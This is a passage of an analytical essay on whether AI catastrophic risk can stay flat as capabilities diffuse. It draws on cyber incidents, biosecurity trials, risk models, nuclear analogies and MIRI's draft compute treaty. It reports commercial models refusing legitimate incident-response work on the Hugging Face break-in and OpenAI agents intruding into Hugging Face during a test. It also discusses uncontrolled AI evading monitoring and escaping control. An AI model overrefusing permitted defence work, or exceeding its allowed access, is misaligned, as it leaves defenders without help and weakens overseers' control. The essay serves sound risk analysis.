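Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described what it believes was a Chinese operation that broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The attackers had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets. They took the attack furthest on two firewalls that appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream found signs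 that the attackers had used Chinese AI models and installed Anthropic's coding tool.

It's hard to say how much credit the defenders deserve. They found the full danger first and had a fix ready, which many people installed quickly. But the flaws were awkward to exploit, because an attack usually had to be customised for each type of server. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly built an attack that worked on ordinary server configurations and kept it private. If criminals had built it first, the same defence might have seemed much less effective.

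Defenders had little time to respond to a WordPress flaw from July. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* reports that tools to exploit it were public within hours of its disclosure. The security company Pixee (2026) reports that researchers had found the flaw with about $25 of computation, and that real attacks began within 72 hours of the patch.

Defensive measures also disrupt services. During the PHP emergency, Japanese banks went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*), and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). On 3 December, Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted (2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Shutting down is a reasonable response once or twice a year. If cheap AI caused such alarms every week, organisations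 would have to choose between constant interruptions and ignoring some of the warnings.

The software evidence suggests that the risk per attacker can fall quickly for well-maintained products and much more slowly for other products. But that evidence mostly concerns ordinary break-ins. A catastrophe would probably require attacks on many essential systems at once, and the organisations that run those systems are often among the slowest to update their software.

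### Biology: defences that somebody has to manufacture

A browser maker can ship many updates during a six-month lag, but a government can't build a vaccine factory in that time. Vaccines and drugs need trials as well as production, and masks need raw materials, storage and transport. AI may speed up vaccine design without speeding up the later steps much. The price of the AI help an attacker needs could fall tenfold in a year, while the price of protective equipment stays about the same.

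The argument for offensive-then-defensive scaling is also weaker here. A software company can remove a flaw permanently, but nobody can patch the human body against every pathogen. Broad defences may work better than preparing for one pathogen at a time, because an attacker can choose another. Toner, who says she isn't a biosecurity expert, gives rough examples: drugs that work against many viruses, better disease detection and stockpiles of equipment. These take years to build, so governments have to start well before the capability spreads. Once in place, they protect against many possible attacks, whoever is responsible.

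The need for equipment, materials and practical skill also slows down anyone trying to make a pathogen, because a model can supply only instructions. Defenders can intervene where attackers buy supplies, for example at the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Wide access to knowledgeable models may therefore not lead to wide access to working weapons.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

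This is some of the best evidence that practical skill remains a barrier, because the trial measured what people did in a laboratory, whereas most tests measure a model's knowledge. But so few participants finished in either group that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled results gave a best estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

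The trial is also dated. Open-weight models have since overtaken the best models of mid-2025, so the result is mildly reassuring about a level of ability that has already spread. It can't show whether the stronger models of late 2026 help novices more, or how much they help people with some training. Those people may be the greater concern, because they have already passed the practical barrier that stopped most participants.

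### Does the same defence work against an uncontrolled AI?

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the hands of criminals, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. More fundamentally, there is no buffer if a leading developer loses control of its newest system, because nobody else has had a comparable system to prepare with. A buffer can exist only if a follower loses control of a system that the leaders already understand.

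Byrnes (2022), in *What Does It Take to Defend the World Against Out-of-Control AGIs?*, is pessimistic even if careful developers have powerful, obedient AI systems before a careless group builds one that doesn't obey. Byrnes argues that destroying things is generally easier than protecting them, and that the obedient systems would have to work under restrictions the other one could ignore. Their owners would want to check their plans, obey the law and get other people's permission. For instance, a government might refuse to let an AI system manage its power grid, even if that were the only reliable way to protect the grid.

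Christiano (2019) set out a more hopeful view in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*. On this view, people with equally capable and obedient AI could do anything an uncontrolled system could do to gain influence. If they start with most of the world's computers, money and factories, they should be able to keep most of the influence. Christiano presents this as an assumption and discusses several ways it could fail.

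The two views differ mainly on whether the contest is over resources or survival. In a long competition for money and computing power, starting with 99 percent of the resources is a large advantage. It helps much less against an AI that can release a pathogen, because the defenders need to keep people alive and a pathogen doesn't harm machines. However, an uncontrolled system that killed everyone would still need electricity and working chips, so it might have to delay an attack until it could run factories without human help. Defenders could use that time to find it and cut off its computers.

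Some defences work equally well against human and AI attackers. A mask filters a virus regardless of who released it, and patching a server closes the flaw to AI systems and criminals alike. Deterrence may work less well against AI systems, because most people who could do great harm are held back partly by fear of prison or retaliation, and an AI system may have no comparable fear. Using more AI for defence may also help an AI attacker if the defending systems share its flaws or goals, a problem that rarely arises with human attackers.

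In a small incident in July 2026, an AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a site for downloading AI models. According to the programmer Willison, the company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it during a test.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of AI monitoring, according to fdaudens in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*. Its staff then needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused to help because their safety filters flagged the investigation as an attack. The team used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting access to their strongest hacking capabilities through special programmes. Such restrictions give selected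 defenders a head start, but the Hugging Face case suggests they can leave others without help in an emergency.

The case shows that ordinary monitoring can catch an AI intruder. It is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a system trying to avoid discovery over months. OpenAI's cooperation also made the clean-up easier. If a system had escaped everyone's control, there might be no developer able to explain what it had done or to shut it down.

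### What pattern of incidents would be reassuring?

Nobody can count catastrophes, so the evidence has to come from smaller incidents. Suppose the number of actors with a dangerous hacking capability grows by 73 percent a year, as in the earlier illustration. If the number of successful serious attacks stays flat, each actor's chance of carrying one out is falling fast enough to offset the growth in actors. If successful serious attacks also grow by 73 percent a year, defences aren't reducing that chance at all. If they grow more slowly than that, defences are helping, but not enough to stop attacks from increasing.

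A rising trend takes longer to detect when incidents are rare. If the expected number of incidents is 10 in the first year and grows by 73 percent a year, it reaches 30 in the third year, and chance alone would almost never produce such a rise. If the expected number starts at 1, it reaches only 3, and there is still about a 20 percent chance of seeing one incident or none in the third year, so a rapidly rising risk could easily look stable.

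The timing of attacks would also help show whether defences are keeping up. If they are, successful attacks should rise briefly after the release of a more capable open-weight model and then fall back, and later peaks should be no higher than earlier ones. It would be a bad sign if each release left the number of successful attacks permanently higher. Attempts are a poor measure because one person with a script can make thousands, so the 24 firewalls matter more than the 50,000 attempts on PHP.

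Researchers can also test defences without waiting for attacks. Every few months, they could have the best open-weight model attack a fixed set of fully updated browsers, servers and industrial systems, and record the cost of the cheapest successful attack on each. If that cost keeps rising while the models get cheaper, defenders are ahead. Researchers should also test systems that are updated with typical delays, because attackers will choose those.

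There have been too few attacks with engineered pathogens to show a trend, and the first large one might be the catastrophe itself. The best substitutes for attack data are repeated laboratory trials with newer models and larger groups, and regular tests of whether DNA suppliers catch suspicious orders. If trial participants and the testers placing orders both succeeded less often as models improved, that would be good evidence that the risk per actor was falling.

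## What reasons are there to expect a flat or falling risk?

Defences against particular attacks can keep the yearly risk flat while AI spreads. The risk could also stay flat or fall because researchers keep learning how to make AI systems safer, and because societies may spend more on safety as they get richer. Each year without a catastrophe is also evidence that the risk was lower than people feared.

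### Safety knowledge accumulates

Once researchers have found a way to detect deception in one model, they may be able to use it on later, stronger models. Safety knowledge is therefore a stock that builds up over time. Gan includes this stock in a formula for the hazard from a leading AI lab:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × exp(−S).

Here λ is the hazard, F is frontier capability and F′ is how fast it rises. The state risk is h(F), and the step risk is k(F) × F′. S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured by the protection it gives. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both risks.

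In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research using 5 percent of the lab's compute cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. A year of this research adds 1.03 to S, which lowers the hazard at any given level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. If capability stood still, the hazard would halve every eight months. If it started at 1 percent a year and fell at this rate, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be only about 1 percent.

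In the earlier illustration, the chance per actor had to fall by 42 percent a year to keep the total hazard flat as AI spread. At Gan's rate, it would fall by 64 percent a year, and the total hazard would fall by 38 percent a year.

Knowledge helps much less if capability outpaces it. At full speed, the lab in Gan's model takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. During that time, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.2 a month, even though knowledge (S) keeps growing. The total chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

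One of the pacing rules that Gan studies does far better. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive. Customers would get nothing from the lab for the whole 30 months.

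These numbers are scenario judgements, and nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the hazard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that full-speed development would carry a 75 percent risk and that a government cap on each company's risk would reduce this to about 40 percent. Gan represented the cap as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much. The 36 percent figure therefore rests on the assumption that a year of extra care would help a lot, and can't be evidence for that assumption. The 75 percent estimate is also at the high end. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

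The results depend heavily on whether knowledge gained from weaker models still applies to stronger ones. In one version, the lab pauses for a year at the start and moves its capability researchers' compute to safety. If all the knowledge carries over, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. If only half of it still applies to the strongest model, the risk falls to about 31 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can add state risk. Gan finds that limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

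The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches its final model. This assumption fits a one-time exit but not indefinite management, which has no final model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country whose safety knowledge grows half as fast. When both countries pause for 24 months, the total risk is 7 percent if the first to finish removes the danger everywhere, and 79 percent if the other country also continues to its final model.

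The second country's slower learning also matters for diffusion. If actors learned at half of Gan's rate, the chance per actor in the earlier illustration would fall by 40 percent a year, slightly less than the 42 percent needed to keep the hazard flat, and the hazard would rise by about 3 percent a year instead of falling. Learning that is fast enough at the frontier could therefore be too slow among followers. People who strip the safeguards from an open-weight model may not use the new knowledge at all.

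Gan's model covers only loss of control, where the argument is most convincing. Research that makes a model follow its user's intentions more reliably does little to stop a user who intends harm, and may even help that user. Other safety research, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, reduces misuse, but mainly while the developer controls access to the model.

### Richer societies buy more safety

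Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world that stopped all technological progress would still face the hazard from its existing technology. Returning to older technology would not help for long either. If a disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, the hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

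They first consider a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then

H = ∫ δ(A) / A′ dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard at level A and A′ is the speed of progress. Dividing by A′ gives the time spent at each level. For example, a level with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year adds 0.1 to H if the world stays there for twenty years, and 0.05 if it stays for ten. Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk, provided that the world eventually becomes safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

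To explain why the world might become safe, they add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Consumption is C = A × x, where x is the share of potential output that people consume. The hazard is

δ = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant and β is larger than α. If x stays the same, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would see its hazard fall.

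A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, because people badly need the consumption. As they get richer, further consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner spends a growing share of output on safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

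In their example, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year. It rises by 2 percent of its value each year for about 25 years, peaks at just under 0.2 percent and then falls. Eventually it shrinks by only 0.4 percent of its value a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is about 65 percent.

The chance of lasting survival is above zero only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough with wealth. Formally, this value is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption, and γ must be greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from economics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some support for the general pattern, concluding that models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with the data.

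The December 2025 version of the paper adds that progress can reduce risk by bringing technological solutions sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The paper also explains that faster growth increases transition risk if running experiments more quickly makes each one more dangerous. Some readers have still taken the conclusion as a general case for speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, quotes that passage but concludes that people reduce risk by outrunning it.

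In the earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because stricter regulation is one of the main ways that growth makes their model world safer. They add that the result applies only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. Slowing work on dangerous AI while continuing to develop vaccines is a different case, and could well reduce the risk.

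The model leaves out the spread of a technology to more actors. Including it would make standing still look even worse, but would also make the Kuznets curve much less certain, because the curve depends on one planner choosing x for the whole world.

Suppose twenty equal countries each choose their own x instead. Each one bears the full cost of its precautions but gets only a twentieth of the benefit, so it takes fewer of them. With the example's parameters, the hazard would peak about a century later, and by then it would be more than ten times as high as under a single planner. If the number of independent actors controlling the same technology kept growing by more than about 0.5 percent a year, the hazard would no longer eventually fall. This calculation is only an illustration, and it leaves out any actor who wants to cause a catastrophe.

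Rivalry makes the problem worse. In a discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar pressure on companies competing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, firms race when the market is large enough, even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A richer world offers a larger market, so growth can strengthen the motive to race as well as the demand for safety.

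The response could also come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that the Kuznets curve depends on people noticing the danger and acting on it. If a powerful AI system's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is increasing the risk, people may never take the precautions.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the more basic claim that the hazard will decline. Many people who worry about existential risk believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous but temporary period after which humanity will be safe. They usually also believe that technology causes most of the danger and is advancing quickly. Thorstad asks why the hazard should fall under those conditions. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, as described by Harris (2023) in *Summary*, finds little evidence that the risk will become very low and stay there. When presenting their own paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner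 agreed that people had defended the time of perils idea "surprisingly little". They offer their model as a defence, and think the current version survives Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft.

Thorstad's doubts are strongest for the very long run. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk has to average less than about 0.7 in a million, and it's hard to see what evidence could justify confidence in a risk that low. A plan to manage AI for fifty years can succeed with a much higher yearly risk. For such a plan, the more serious problem with the Kuznets curve is its slowness, because governments usually take years to change their priorities, while the price of a given AI capability can fall several-fold in a single year.

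### Every safe year is evidence

A long period without a catastrophe should lower people's estimate of the hazard. The table shows how quickly the estimate falls for someone who thinks the hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent a year, which makes their first estimate 2.55 percent.

| Years without a catastrophe (illustration) | Chance that the hazard is 5% | Expected hazard |
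|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.55% a year |
| 10 | 38% | 1.96% a year |
| 20 | 27% | 1.44% a year |
| 50 | 8% | 0.49% a year |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.14% a year |

People planning today will overestimate the danger of indefinite management if they average their guesses into a single yearly figure and apply it for decades. Someone who treated 2.55 percent as a known, constant hazard would expect a 72 percent chance of catastrophe within fifty years. Taking the uncertainty into account, the chance is 48 percent, because catastrophe tends to come early in the cases where the hazard is high, and in the others the hazard is only 0.1 percent.

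The estimate falls even though the danger itself doesn't change. Of 1,000 separate worlds, half with a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent and half with a yearly hazard of 5 percent, about 476 of the safer worlds and 41 of the more dangerous ones would remain after fifty years. The average hazard would fall from 2.55 percent to about 0.5 percent because most of the dangerous worlds would be gone, but the 41 that remained would still face a hazard of 5 percent a year.

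The calculation also assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard instead doubles every ten years in all the worlds, practically none of those that started at 5 percent a year will last fifty years, but nearly two thirds of those that started at 0.1 percent will. The inhabitants of the surviving worlds can be almost certain that they started with the lower hazard, but by then it will have risen to 3.2 percent a year, above the original estimate of 2.55 percent.

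For the same reason, the years before a capability existed are poor evidence about its risks. Humanity's long history shows that natural disasters rarely cause extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based partly on the survival of other mammal species, that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year. But nobody could use an AI model to design a pathogen in the Middle Ages, so surviving the Middle Ages is almost no evidence about that danger. If a dangerous capability has existed for two years without a catastrophe, that record lowers the estimate in the example only from 2.55 to 2.43 percent.

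The record for wide access is even shorter. A capability that five companies have held safely for three years may become available to thousands of people when somebody releases an open-weight model. Those three years are evidence about the companies' conduct and the model's tendency to cause accidents, but only weak evidence about what thousands of less careful users will do with it.

Some philosophers also doubt that humanity's survival so far is strong evidence of low risk, since nobody would be around to observe extinction. Near misses and smaller disasters mostly avoid this problem, because people usually survive to count them. A long period with many capable actors and few serious incidents would therefore be more reassuring than survival alone.

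### Did nuclear weapons spread as people feared?

Nuclear weapons, which have a much longer record than AI, show that predictions of rapid spread can be wrong. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries do. The number has grown by an average of 1.3 percent a year, compared with 73 percent in the illustration for AI.

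Some countries have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine transferred the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia. Several others, including Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, started work towards a bomb and stopped.

Obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium was a bigger obstacle to building nuclear weapons than a lack of knowledge. In a US government experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from public information. Producing either material takes large, expensive plants that foreign governments can often detect, and a country that has bought or stolen enough for one bomb can't copy the material to make more.

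Treaties and security guarantees reduced the number of countries that tried to build nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which could otherwise have built their own bombs. It pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. These measures did not stop India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

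AI shares some of these features, mainly at the frontier.

| What limited nuclear weapons | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Scarce material that nobody can copy | Partly: training a frontier model needs many advanced chips, but anyone can copy the finished model |
| A fixed minimum amount of material | No: the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling |
| Large facilities that others can detect | Yes for the largest data centres, much less for small ones |
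| Few actors who want the weapon | No: the same models have many ordinary uses |
| Guarantees from a powerful ally | Possibly for states, but not for companies or individuals |

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and frontier training requires many of them. But the minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has hardly changed since the 1940s, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall about tenfold a year. So a limit on chips that stops a country from training a dangerous model this year may not stop a company from training one in three years.

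Demand is another difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, and hardly any businesses have a use for the weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose a technology that its companies, hospitals and universities want to use. A security guarantee from an ally could reduce its fear of attack but would not replace those benefits. The ally might be able to offer access to its own models instead, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology, while keeping control of the weights.

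It is also hard to know how much good management contributed to the nuclear record. The number of nuclear states stayed low, but the world came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when only four states had the weapons. Limiting N helped, but it did not make p small. Even so, the nuclear case is good evidence that governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology for decades when it depends on something scarce and visible. Training new frontier AI models fits that description much better than using old ones does.

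## Can laws and treaties hold the risk flat?

Most proposals to restrain AI by law or treaty limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Advanced chips are scarce and hard to hide in large numbers, so inspectors can check whether people obey, and the number of capable actors stays small. But the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so a fixed limit permits increasingly capable models.

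Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 100 times as much compute as the law allows. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, developers can train such a model within the limit after ln 100 / ln r years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (illustration) | Years until the capability fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |
| 20 times | 1.5 |

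After that, anyone with enough chips can legally develop the capability. A starting margin of 10,000 instead of 100 would only double these times, and the law would also forbid training runs a hundred times smaller, most of them harmless.

### The limits in one draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft treaty that borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a detailed draft. MIRI thinks that AI development is on course to cause human extinction. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

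Their draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly less compute than some near-frontier models of 2025 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that inspectors monitor.

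With 16 H100s, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. A group small enough to escape monitoring therefore can't practically break the main limit. But if compute needs fall tenfold a year, then after two years a one-week run on 16 H100s will produce a model as capable as one that took 10^24 FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly fall, at which rate this would take 4.2 years, but they take the threefold figure from the 2024 estimate that leaves out post-training.

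### What would keep a limit effective?

Governments could lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would test legally trained models to learn how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute can now be. The head of that body could change the limits immediately for thirty days, but the United States and China would both have to approve any longer change. Lower limits would also restrict people with harmless uses for AI. If the limit fell tenfold a year from 10^24 FLOP, it would reach 10^20 after four years, which is roughly the amount of compute used to train the protein model AlphaFold. The draft allows exemptions for medicine and other safe uses, but officials would have to judge which uses are safe.

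Inspectors would also have to watch smaller groups of chips. To keep up with a tenfold yearly fall, the threshold of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single chip in about fourteen months, or in two and a half years with a threefold fall. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. If the trend continued, home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues consider it wrong to monitor home computers, whether or not it would work.

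For this reason, their draft also restricts research that makes training cheaper. The restrictions cover work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread one training run over many small sites. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. About 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, by the draft's estimate, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

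Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but might miss a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers. A single discovery could greatly reduce the compute needed. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of normal progress.

A ban on new open-weight releases would need much less surveillance, because only a few companies release the strongest models. But it has to come before a dangerous model is public. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of the weights were public or soon would be. The draft lets people keep running these models and forbids only modifications that take more than 10^23 FLOP. This does little against misuse, since removing a model's safeguards is often easy. A ban could also leave some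 defenders without help. Hugging Face staff, for example, relied on an open-weight model after a break-in at the company.

Governments have to control the use of models as well as their training if someone can cause a catastrophe just by running an existing model, or if existing models can do much of the research needed to build stronger ones. Controls on use are more invasive because inspectors need to know what people are doing with their chips. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models weren't obviously capable of advancing superintelligence research very much. Models have improved greatly since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need to control their use.

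### Surveillance, force and concentrated power

All these measures give a lot of power to whoever enforces them. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China start as the only members of the council that runs the agreement, and each can veto any decision. Inspectors have continuous access to data centres. Chips with tamper-proof built-in monitoring might make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

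They accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that private development would be worse because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This comparison depends on their view that superintelligence is coming soon. For someone who thinks it is decades away, the harm from surveillance is more certain than the danger it would prevent.

In their research agenda for MIRI, published six months before the draft, Barnett and Scher rate a worldwide halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for "lock-in", such as a permanent global dictatorship. So even supporters of a halt expect it to replace some of the danger from AI with a political danger.

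The low rating for war is debatable. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, MIRI's draft lets members sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, including in countries that never signed. Members promise not to retaliate against each other for such attacks, but a country outside the treaty has made no such promise and may have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort and think the threat of it would usually be enough.

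### Does diffusion slow down when the frontier stops?

Researchers have measured how fast compute needs fall only while leading developers kept building better models, so followers could always learn from a model ahead of their own. If the leaders stop, followers will have no such model to learn from for capabilities that nobody has reached yet. Compute needs for those capabilities may then fall much more slowly than the measured rates.

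They may still be about right for capabilities that existing models already have. Developers trying to match a model from before the halt can still learn from it, at least if its weights are public or its developer still sells access. A halt could therefore delay new dangers for a long time but do little to stop existing ones from spreading.

Nobody has ever halted frontier AI development, so there is no data on how large the effect would be. Barnett and Scher give several reasons a rogue group might find it increasingly hard to improve algorithms. The easy ideas may run out, or further progress may take above-human ability. The group might also lack chips and other resources. Years of secret work at leading companies could leave outsiders further behind. But Barnett and Scher also ask whether researchers with less compute would put more effort into efficient methods.

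Suppose a halt slowed the yearly fall in compute needs from tenfold to 1.5-fold. A capability that needs 100 times the compute limit would then take 11 years to fit under it, instead of two. With a 1.2-fold fall, it would take 25 years. To keep it above the limit for fifty years, compute needs could fall by no more than about 9 percent a year. These rates are illustrative, but a research ban would have to be very strict to support a fixed limit for several decades.

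Chips and knowledge also remain after a halt. MIRI's draft lets people keep running older models, and companies may keep making new chips for this purpose. Users could find better ways to use an old model without training it. Scher and colleagues give new prompting methods as an example and would have the technical body watch for them.

### How long could two rivals keep a pause going?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries, a leader with capability F and a follower with capability B. The follower's monthly progress is

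B′ = R + δ × (F − B),

where R is progress from its own research and the second term is diffusion from the leader. In the main scenario, diffusion closes δ = 10.6 percent of the gap each month and provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

Diffusion slows after the leader stops, because the follower has less and less left to copy. If R stayed constant, the follower would catch up after ln(1 + δG/R)/δ months, where G is the gap when the leader stops. In the full model R grows, and a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If it had kept pace through its own research alone, it would need only six. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and chose the rate of diffusion to match it, so it is not a finding of the model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around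 six months.

Now suppose both countries pause. Each continues its safety research, and the gap between them stays the same. But the number of chips keeps growing, and total compute in the model doubles every six months. A follower that starts a secret project late in the pause therefore makes faster progress than one that starts early, so the leader has less time to detect the project and respond.

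Whether the pause lasts depends on how much a country can expect to gain by cheating. In the worked example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. If there is less time to respond, inspectors must look harder to reach the same 32 percent, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race.

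| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, the two countries can no longer agree on enough monitoring to deter cheating, even though neither has gained on the other.

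Better terms extend the agreement. If the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Gan assumes this cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which keeps the agreement going until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The calculation stops applying at that point because, with only about four months of the planned 36-month pause left, a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Month 31.8 therefore doesn't mark a breakdown in cooperation.

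Under worse conditions, cooperation ends sooner or never begins. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, it never begins. It also never begins if the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

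The dates depend on many assumptions. Gan chose the national values and the monitoring cost for illustration. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a country that starts cheating can't stop, and that the follower's time to detect cheating by the leader stays at 12 months. It also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the main scenario it wouldn't be, because a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be first to reach AI that beats the top human experts.

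The example also gives a race a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent in the scenario that the rest of the model comes from. If governments believed the higher figure, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, and the rival would know this, so the threat of a race would not deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, but cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, avoiding a race is worth less, and cooperation lasts for 0.1 months. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

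The general result, that growing compute shortens the time to respond, is more reliable. If compute stopped growing, the response time in the model would stop shrinking too. A treaty can also deter cheating without making it likely to fail. A country might cheat anyway because its leaders had misjudged the odds, and at the minimum level of monitoring it would succeed 68 percent of the time.

### How long should a pause last?

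In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which calls for a shorter pause than MIRI wants. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready. The group's *AI 2040* recommends the plan through a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

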